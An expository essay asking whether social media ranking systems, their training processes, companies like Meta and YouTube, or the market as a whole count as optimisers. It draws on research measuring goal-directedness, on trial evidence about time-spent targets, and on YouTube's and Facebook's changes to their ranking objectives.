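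Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If its actions start to have different consequences, retraining it will generally produce a different policy, whereas a frozen policy will carry on as before. The training process is therefore an agent, and the frozen policy generally is not. A frozen system can be an exception if it can detect the change and make a new plan, because it would still adapt. For simple systems, though, Kenton and colleagues think much of the goal-directedness comes from the process that made them.

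This test is stricter than Flint's, which the thermostat, together with its heater and room, passed. Opening a window moves the room away from its target temperature but doesn't change how the heater affects it, whereas rewiring the heater changes what the thermostat's actions do.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The adaptation test gives a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which is closer to Dennett's view. It also shows that the adaptation test can give different answers for essentially the same mouse, depending on whether the modeller labelled certain variables as "mechanisms" beforehand. The paper proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is optimising a particular utility function,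 a rule that gives each outcome a numerical value.

The calculation has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For every level of success that the system could achieve, the observer therefore works out the most random behaviour that would produce it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success.) The observer then picks whichever of these predictions best fits the actual behaviour and compares it with a blind guess. For a single decision:

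MEG = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 in natural-log units. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum with two options. The 80% mouse therefore scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

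A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, and easy outcomes tend to score lower than difficult ones. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a program had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. When they extended the goal region from one square to three along each of two edges, the best policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Many routes now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the program was pursuing the goal. Similarly, if almost any order of posts would keep a user up until midnight, her still being awake is very weak evidence of what the feed is optimising.

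### The missing sign

MEG has a serious gap as a way of judging whether a system works against people, because it gives the same score for a utility function and its negative. The set of predictions covers every attainable level of success, including the worst, so a mouse that consistently walks away from the cheese is as predictable as one that consistently walks towards it. The paper defends this on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is unlikely to be one.

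A footnote also gives a signed version, which multiplies the score by −1 if the system does worse on the utility function than random behaviour would. The two versions compare as follows for the mouse.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Plain MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The same test can be applied to a feed, with "the user gets what she would want on reflection" in place of the cheese. Plain MEG would give the same score to a service that reliably satisfied this preference and one that reliably defeated it. Signed MEG would separate them, but its baseline is showing people posts completely at random, which would probably please hardly anyone. A feed could therefore earn a positive score and still serve its users much worse than another feed the company could have built.

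A negative score wouldn't settle the matter either, because a system might consistently defeat a preference as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. MEG also has trouble telling means from ends. A system that can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one provably scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. If a ranking affected a company's revenue only through clicks, for example, it would score at least as high for clicks as for revenue. Separating the two takes an experiment like the one with the free cheese, in which revenue no longer depends on clicks.

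Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to this case by searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. Their example is a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. They did not test a real recommender, which would be difficult because the method requires running different policies in the same environment. For a feed, that means showing people different rankings, so records of what it has already shown are not enough. A platform that runs A/B tests can do some of this, but outsiders usually can't. The calculation may also be impractical for a system with very many variables.

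Someone also has to choose which variables the goal can be about. If they include the system's own outputs, any system that always responds the same way to the same input can get the maximum score, since its goal could be to produce exactly those outputs. If they leave out the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be far too low. The paper therefore treats a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but does not treat a low score as evidence against it.

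### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these difficulties can't be resolved. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and nobody can measure goal-directedness as an objective property of the system.

Part of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. These are different goals, but the mouse's behaviour fits all of them. Similarly, a feed's behaviour may fit the pursuit of clicks, viewing time, return visits or advertising revenue, because these usually rise and fall together.

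Some of their other examples are less persuasive. They imagine a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and conclude that the definition is too permissive without a qualification. But MEG gives every behaviour in that grid a score of zero, which seems right for an outcome the mouse cannot affect.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reach a similar conclusion more systematically. They argue that anyone who calls something an agent has already decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these decisions a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could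 have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's requirement that the goal be useful for prediction.

Other researchers disagree about how far to take this. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether any test could, in principle, separate agents from non-agents. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that making agency depend on a frame of reference turns it into a property of the observer's perspective. It proposes classifying systems by how they process information, and restricts genuine agency to the highest of three classes. As the title suggests, this is a necessary condition, so a system could meet it and still not be an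 agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, says the field still needs precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

MEG can be useful even though it depends on a choice of frame. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who choose the same frame will agree on how fast a train is going. Likewise, two people who agree on the boundary of a system, the variables and the utility function should calculate the same MEG. They can also test whether the goal they attributed to the system predicts what it does next. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear. They reject the further claim that the score reveals a goal inside the system.

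Experiments can also resolve some of the ambiguity about how to describe a goal. The choice between two descriptions hardly matters if they predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. Otherwise, someone can create a situation where the predictions differ. To find out whether a feed's training process favours clicks or viewing time, engineers could make a group of posts attract more clicks but less viewing, retrain the system and see whether it shows those posts more often. The answer would hold only for that training process under those conditions.

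### Several agents at once

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is that the usual models describe one agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell before choosing its own move. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A platform has the same problem on a far larger scale, because users, advertisers and people who post all react to the ranking and to each other.

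*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a partial answer. It treats a group as a single agent when doing so correctly predicts what the group will do, including after someone intervenes. Anything, even a rock, can count as an agent if its supposed goal makes it indifferent between all outcomes, because then whatever it does is optimal. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

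One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is an actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, predicts the reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, chooses the action the critic rates most highly. The critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at a high rating, so neither aims directly at the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a less detailed description could treat the pair as one agent pursuing the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is valid for a simple version with one decision.

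They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with the assumption that pollution would stay the same. When countries adopted the median vote, treating them as agents cut the prediction error by 88.6%. With a more elaborate voting system that gives people a reason to vote honestly, the reduction was 95%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no change.

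The citizens were similar in all three cases, so whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it combined their votes. The simulation is deliberately simple and meant as a proof of concept. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a company has a goal just because its managers do, or that it lacks one just because they disagree.

### Looking inside

All these methods infer goals from behaviour, but some researchers have looked for signs of goals inside AI systems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose that a policy is goal-directed to the extent that it looks like a near-optimal way of earning rewards, especially rewards available in only a few situations, which favour planning ahead. To apply the idea to language models, they trained some versions of Meta's Llama 2 on every word of their training examples and others on just one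 or ten words. A second program learned to use the versions' internal activity to tell them apart, and could still do so on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but Xu and Rivera assumed, rather than showed, that a model trained on fewer words pursues a goal more strongly.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then used a second program to predict the task from each network's weights. Its predictions were no better than chance. They acknowledge that the second program may have been unsuited to the job. The result also doesn't rule out identifying a goal from a network's activity while it runs.

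In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a maze towards a goal square. The model performed about as well when they rotated or mirrored the maze, which suggests that it was responding to the goal and not to a familiar layout. But it was also drawn to a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

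They then trained small networks to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. The reconstructions were roughly right about where the model and the goal were, but vague about the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one may be correct. The researchers also had little success changing the model's moves by altering this activity, so they have not established that the model relies on the representation they decoded.

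Even so, the experiment separates two explanations of failure that look the same from outside. A system may do badly at a goal because it isn't pursuing it, or because it is pursuing it with an inaccurate model of the world. A feed full of posts that a user dislikes could come from a system that gives her preferences no weight, or from one that gives them weight but estimates them wrongly.

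## Which part does the optimising: model, training process, company or market?

When someone opens Instagram, a ranking model scores the posts she might see. A training process produced the model, managers at Meta chose what that process should measure, and TikTok and YouTube compete with Instagram for her time. Anyone who calls the attention economy an optimiser could mean any of these. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition of an optimising system leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which part is its surroundings.

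### The ranking model

Search is easiest to find in ranking, where software scores several hundred posts by an explicit formula and puts the highest at the top. This meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. The trained network only returns a set of probabilities for one user and one post at a time, much as a network that labels photographs returns a label. The ordinary code around it holds the list of candidate posts, applies the formula and sorts the results, so by this definition the optimiser is the network and that code together.

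By Yudkowsky's formula, picking the highest-scoring of 500 posts takes about 9 bits of optimisation, and picking the highest-scoring of X's roughly 1,700 candidates takes 10.7. But the scores rest on predictions that are individually poor. The system has far more power over the order of the posts than over how people respond to them.

The model's weights stay the same between training runs, but it can still respond to the user because its inputs include what she did recently. If she stops watching football and takes up cookery videos, the same model will show her less football. It works like a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule as the temperature changes.

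Suppose teenagers start sharing posts to make fun of them, and these posts put their friends off the app. The frozen system would still give each share a weight of ten, as in the illustrative formula from the first section, and would keep promoting the posts. It therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation.

### The training process

The system adapts through retraining and live testing, which have different targets. Retraining adjusts the network until its predictions match what users did. Its target is accuracy, so a network that correctly predicted that nobody would share anything would score perfectly. Live testing is the step that raises engagement, because the company keeps the versions that increase it.

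In the sharing example, retraining would keep the predictions of shares accurate but leave the weight at ten. A long enough live test would show that people were leaving. An engineer, or an algorithm that searches for better weights, could then reduce the weight.

The whole cycle passes most of the tests. It is selection in Demski's sense, and it is easier to study than most because the company can list the versions it tried, how each scored and which it kept. If tastes shift or a faulty update drives people away, later rounds tend to bring the measure back up. Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, and their reasoning also applies to this cycle if the live tests are included in it. People are often part of the cycle, because engineers propose changes and managers decide what to launch.

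A company that chooses product changes by testing them can respond only to what each test detects. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that US school districts filed in their lawsuit against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, describes an example. In an internal presentation about Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, Meta staff counted more than 100 launches in the first half of 2021, 17 of which led to "integrity regressions". Integrity is Meta's word for keeping harmful content and behaviour off its services. A witness said that the company did not test how the launches affected one another, and later found that together they had made integrity worse. The districts' lawyers chose these extracts to win a case, but it is plausible that changes can each pass their own test and still do damage in combination.

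### Targets for time

A company can also choose what the training process aims at, and some of these choices are on record. *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* (Efrati) reports that in the autumn of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of raising viewing tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. A billion hours a day was about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) dates the goal to 2013.

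The billion-hour target came up again in February 2026, when a 20-year-old woman named Kaley took Meta and YouTube to trial in Los Angeles over harm to her mental health. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reported that Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, told the jury that the service is "not designed to maximize time" but to give people value. He added that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure, because it wants people to find something to watch quickly. His point about scrolling is fair, but the target counted time spent watching videos.

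Meta's documents cover a longer period. Island Times' *Mark Zuckerberg tells court Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screen* describes emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentage points. Another document shown to the jury included a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, according to OPB's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (2026). The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, an account of a later trial in Oakland, describes a 2016 email that gave the overall company goal as "teen time spent". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for regulation, lists an email reporting that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017.

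In a deposition played to a jury in New Mexico, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that Meta had used other measures for most of the past ten years (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He told the Los Angeles jury that the company had turned to "utility" instead of time spent (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

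Two later documents make the change look less complete. In a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* quotes the review, but notes that most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that jurors also saw "milestones" for daily use of Instagram, which rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable, and said assuming people will use a valuable product more is different from telling a team to make them do so.

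He is right that a milestone could be a forecast and not a target. One way to tell them apart is to look at what managers do when use falls short, and the school districts' brief is more informative about this than any single email. By 2015 internal reports warned that teenagers were losing interest. The company then rushed out Facebook Live, which lets people broadcast video, and tried to win teenagers over one school at a time, with notifications aimed at pupils of particular schools. After TikTok's US launch in 2018 slowed Instagram's growth among teenagers, Meta built Reels, and a witness described "clear market competitive motivations to build that product fast". An internal document about 2022 reported that Reels had closed much of the gap with TikTok but was still well behind.

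That is a disturbance followed by a partial recovery, which Meta achieved by trying new methods when the old ones stopped working. This is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour but weaker evidence about which goal, since falling use threatens growth and revenue as well as time spent. In the same brief, Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, recalls bonuses for teams that significantly boosted engagement, which he defined to include interactions, time and frequency of visits. Another message quoted there lists sneaking a look at one's phone during a chemistry lesson as something to "optimize for", though it ends with a smiley and may have been a joke.

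The courts have not decided whether Meta maximises users' time on its platforms. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Negligence is a failure to take enough care, and a company can be negligent about an effect it never aimed at. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The Oakland trial ended in August without a ruling, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

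### Can a company have a goal?

Talk of what Meta wants could be shorthand for what Zuckerberg and his colleagues want. It could also be literal, since the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can itself be an agent. They hold that an agent needs some representation of how things are, some motivation about how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. Some groups also meet these conditions, if they are organised so that their judgements and decisions are consistent with one another.

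Holding them together is harder than it looks. Suppose three executives agree to launch a feature if and only if it would increase use and do no harm.

| | Will it raise use? | Is it harmless? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three take a majority vote on every question, they contradict themselves, because they find both conditions satisfied and still refuse to launch. They can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and letting the rule decide, but the company will then launch a feature that two of the three oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent can't always follow the majority on each question, so its views are not simply the sum of its members' views.

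A company that launches whatever passes its tests is using the second procedure. It could end up with a feed that most of its executives would not have chosen, even if no one broke a rule. The voting rule mattered in a similar way for the simulated countries in the previous section.

Meta seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It learns about its situation from researchers and usage figures, has written goals, and can build products and pay bonuses. Several of the emails suggest, though, that its goals began with the chief executive. If he can set the goal by himself, calling the company an agent adds little to calling him one. But he doesn't choose the individual changes that thousands of employees make to pursue that goal, and the company's targets and bonuses predict those changes better than his private wishes do.

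### Many aims and no single number

Some economists would object that real firms do not maximise anything. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and who often deal with conflicting goals at different times instead of reconciling them. Herbert Simon thought managers usually "satisfice", meaning they look only until they find an option that is good enough.

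There is plenty of support for this in the trials. Mosseri's review mentioned cultural relevance, time and sharing. An expert witness whom Meta later withdrew accepted that the company also tracks how much it earns from each minute a person spends on Facebook. Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that profiting from decisions that are bad for people's well-being is not good for the company in the long run. YouTube added viewing timers and prompts to take a break. Instagram introduced a feature in 2021 to help teenagers limit their use, but fewer took it up than Mosseri had hoped, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

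Zuckerberg also said that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, according to Daily Journal. A firm that cared only about this quarter's revenue would hardly have made them its top priority. Internal figures in the school districts' brief suggest that Meta was considering long-term revenue. It valued a user who joined Facebook at 13 at about $350 over their lifetime, more than one who joined later in their teens, because the 13-year-olds stayed longer. In 2018 it estimated the present value of its losses among teenagers at about $12 billion.

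A system can have several aims and still optimise. The illustrative value formula has seven terms and produces one ranking. There is little evidence on whether the company trades its aims off consistently, which is what matters here. In his deposition, Simons recalled one case second-hand. A colleague wanted to stop the advertising system from showing new mothers adverts that made them feel bad about their bodies, but couldn't get the change launched because people would have clicked on fewer adverts and revenue would have fallen. The timers and prompts are weak evidence on the other side, because people can ignore them and so they may reduce viewing time very little.

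Satisficing is a better objection to the word "maximise" than to the word "optimiser", because a target of 46 minutes a day is enough to meet Flint's definition. A company content with 46 minutes would stop trying once it got there. But if its managers raised the target every year, outsiders would find it hard to tell satisficing from maximising.

### Competition without a planner

Competition can favour some outcomes even though nobody sets a target for the whole market. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, with filling stations on only one road. An observer who knows which road has the stations can predict where the travellers still moving will be. Alchian argued that competition could likewise select profitable firms even if their managers didn't know what they were doing right.

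Companies in the attention economy depend on users' time. In remarks published by Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, YouTube's chief executive said that creators, the people who make the videos, attract two billion viewers a day, and that those viewers attract advertisers. Time is also a measure of competition between companies. In its antitrust case against Meta, the FTC, the US competition regulator, put the company's market share at 78% of monthly users and 85% of time spent. (The judge rejected the case in November 2025, partly because he thought that TikTok belonged in the same market.) California Insider reported that Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury that time spent is one of the few ways a technology company can measure itself against competitors.

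Selection also needs successful designs to spread, and platforms spread them by copying each other. Reels imitated TikTok's endless feed of short videos. According to Feiner (2026), Mosseri said that TikTok and YouTube had in turn become more like Instagram, though he was testifying for a company that stood to gain from having many similar rivals. For instance, TikTok had added a tab for friends' videos, but it accounted for only about 1% of viewing.

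Market competition is a crude search method because there are only a few large services, and they last for years. If one of eight equally promising apps survives, competition has contributed 3 bits of optimisation, about a third of what a ranking system contributes when it chooses one post from 500. Large companies can also buy a threatening rival instead of losing to it, as Facebook did with Instagram in 2012.

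Users do some of the selecting. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate whose organisation Meta pays for advisory work, switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and went back. He told Sataua that the algorithm had been benefiting him in some ways (*Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, 2026). If even a critic of ranked feeds returns to one, a service that gave up ranking would probably lose users. His reason also suggests that competition can favour useful feeds as well as habit-forming ones.

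Creators also do part of the optimising, although the platform doesn't employ them. A ranking system can choose only among posts that exist, and people who depend on views learn what it rewards. Hutchinson's article on X's weights, which the first section drew on, presents them as a guide to posting strategy. Creators can also copy whatever did well last week without reading the code. If comments earn three times as many points as likes, more videos will end with a provocative question. The supply of posts therefore shifts towards what the formula scores highly, even if the model doesn't change.

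### The race that nobody wants

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this kind of competition with a lake of a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined pollution wipes out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who turns his off earns $999 and costs each of the others only $1. The others have the same incentive, so the lake ends up polluted again even though every owner would have preferred it clean.

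An app's equivalent of a filter might be a feed that ends, or no notifications at night. A company that makes such a change alone loses users' time to its rivals, even if all of them would accept it as a common rule. Meta's settlement with the states may test this, because it includes a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram. If Alexander's reasoning applies, children will spend some of the lost minutes on TikTok and YouTube.

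The comparison with the fish farmers is limited because they harm themselves, whereas a feed that holds people too long mainly harms the people watching and earns the company advertising revenue. A company with no rivals would still earn more by keeping people longer. Competition therefore did not create the incentive, though it makes restraint more expensive and leads companies to release products sooner.

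### Is the whole thing an agent?

Many people can reliably produce a result that none of them wants. Drivers heading home at six cause a traffic jam every weekday, and the jam forms even if one of them stays at the office. On this view, the attention economy has no goals of its own, just as traffic has none. "The attention economy wants your time" is then a figure of speech, and the real goals belong to companies, creators and advertisers.

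The traffic example shows that regularity isn't enough to count as optimising. Unlike a traffic jam, a market has members that change their methods when the rewards change. If advertisers began to pay for something other than attention, companies that noticed would redesign their products and the others would shrink. This also suggests that holding attention is a means to revenue, just as the mouse's position was a means to cheese.

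The companies in the market seem to be adapting, rather than the market as a whole. Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether treating a group as one agent predicts its behaviour. A single agent that wanted as much human attention as possible would not care which app received it, but Meta cared very much. Its staff estimated that TikTok was responsible for 40% of a fall in time spent on Instagram, according to Feiner, and the company raced to win that time back. Teams inside Meta may compete for users too, but an executive can move staff and money between them for the good of the whole company, and no one can do that for the market.

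The attention economy as a whole is hard to describe as an agent. It fits Flint's sense of an optimising system better, because competition can push very different services towards designs that hold attention and can replace a service that fails. That tendency would last only as long as holding attention is profitable.

The table applies three of the earlier tests to each level: whether it searches (Hubinger and colleagues), whether it recovers after a disturbance (Flint), and whether it adapts (Kenton and colleagues).

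| Level | Search | Recovery after disturbance | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranking model, with the code that sorts its scores | Yes, over the available posts, by an explicit formula | Limited: it responds to a user's latest behaviour but only by a fixed rule | No, until someone retrains it or changes the formula |
| Training process, including live tests | Yes, over network weights and versions of the feed | Yes, if the disturbance shows up in the measures | Yes, towards a target that the company chooses |
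| Company | Yes, but over a few plans and with several aims | Yes in documented cases, such as Meta's partial recovery after TikTok's arrival | Yes, and it can also change the target |
| Market | No central search, only selection among rival services and posts | Probably, while attention remains profitable | Only through its members |

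## What happens when a platform's objective is changed?

If a platform is an optimiser, giving it a new objective should lead creators to make whatever the new ranking promotes and substantially change what users see and do. A rule that blocks only one route to the old objective should have less effect, because other routes remain open. YouTube and Facebook have both changed what their feeds are optimised for, and company statements and leaked documents contain enough figures for a rough check of these predictions.

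### YouTube moves from clicks to viewing time

Until 2012 YouTube chose its suggested videos by the number of clicks they received. In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced a new system and compared the old one to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Ranking by clicks rewarded a misleading title or, in an example from YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a thumbnail of somebody's cleavage. The new system favoured videos that led people to spend longer on the site, counting time spent on whatever they watched next. YouTube later applied the same principle to search.

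Views fell by 20% immediately after YouTube began emphasizing watch time over clicks, according to a 2021 post for the company by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive. YouTube said at the time that total viewing had risen straight away. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen, although Softpedia may have assumed that fewer views meant less viewing. The article put the average at 3.95 minutes per video, up 17% from 3.39 in January. The average would have had to rise by 25% to make up for a 20% fall in views, so these figures seem inconsistent with YouTube's claim, but they may cover different periods.

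Viewing did grow in the longer run. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports the company's figure of 50% a year. Nobody outside YouTube can say how much of that growth came from the new objective, since more people were getting smartphones and more creators were uploading videos anyway. The immediate fall in views is better evidence that the change in ranking had an effect, because neither the audience nor the stock of videos could have changed much overnight.

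Creators adapted within months. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others lengthened them to gain more watch time. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire, because it was ranking videos by their contribution to a whole viewing session. Creators evidently respond to what they believe a formula rewards, and that belief may be wrong.

Viewing time also had faults as an objective. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In his post, Goodrow concedes that not all viewing is equal, and mentions nights when he stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model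 predicts the ratings they would have given.

Goodrow doesn't treat surveys as sufficient either. A viewer may love a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube would still rather not recommend it. The company pays people to assess such "borderline" videos and trains another model on their judgements. When it began ranking these videos lower in 2019, Americans watched 70% less of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to, a large effect for a change in ranking. Goodrow doesn't say how much weight predicted star ratings get relative to viewing time, which would be more useful for judging whether satisfaction has really become the objective.

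### Facebook awards points for conversation

Facebook's change followed a bad year. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the service. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, which show that the company built a new measure in just over a month. It called the measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and based the weights partly on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they valued. The version for the first half of 2018 awarded these points:

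| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of about five different words was long enough to be significant. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Ten such comments were therefore worth as much as 300 likes from the same people. (Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the same values except for event invitations.)

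When Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. At the end of the month, Facebook (2018) told investors that it had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was a fall of about 5%, or about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The fall came in the last three months of 2017, before the new MSI formula, and BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* attributes it to measures such as showing fewer viral videos. Facebook was willing to give up this time while its business was growing very fast. WGBH (2018) notes that the number of daily users still rose slightly, and the company's advertising revenue for the quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier.

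The evidence about MSI is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to a 2019 research note quoted by Metz, MSI increased daily users, revenue and time in the News Feed. Both accounts could be right about time if people spent less time in other parts of the app, but neither gives a figure for it.

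Publishers and politicians quickly noticed the effects of Facebook's change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a post about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own analysis that November supported him. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

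In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but used what worked. The parties were explaining their own bad behaviour to the company they blamed for it. But similar complaints reached Facebook from Taiwan and India, and the parties would have had little reason to admit to a change that hadn't happened.

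Angry reactions to posts by members of the US Congress were already rising before MSI. Pew Research Center counted reactions to 360,173 of these posts between February 2016 and July 2017, a period that included a presidential election, and found that use of the "angry" emoji rose by 385%. Facebook had also given emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, so the 2018 formula kept an existing incentive and added a much larger one for comments.

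### What partial constraints achieved

Facebook's staff tried to limit the damage without replacing the formula. One method was to halve the score of a post that the company's software classified as bad. This usually moved the post far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of reporting on the leaked documents, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. The engineers had simply set the penalty too low for the most viral posts, which were the ones they most needed to stop.

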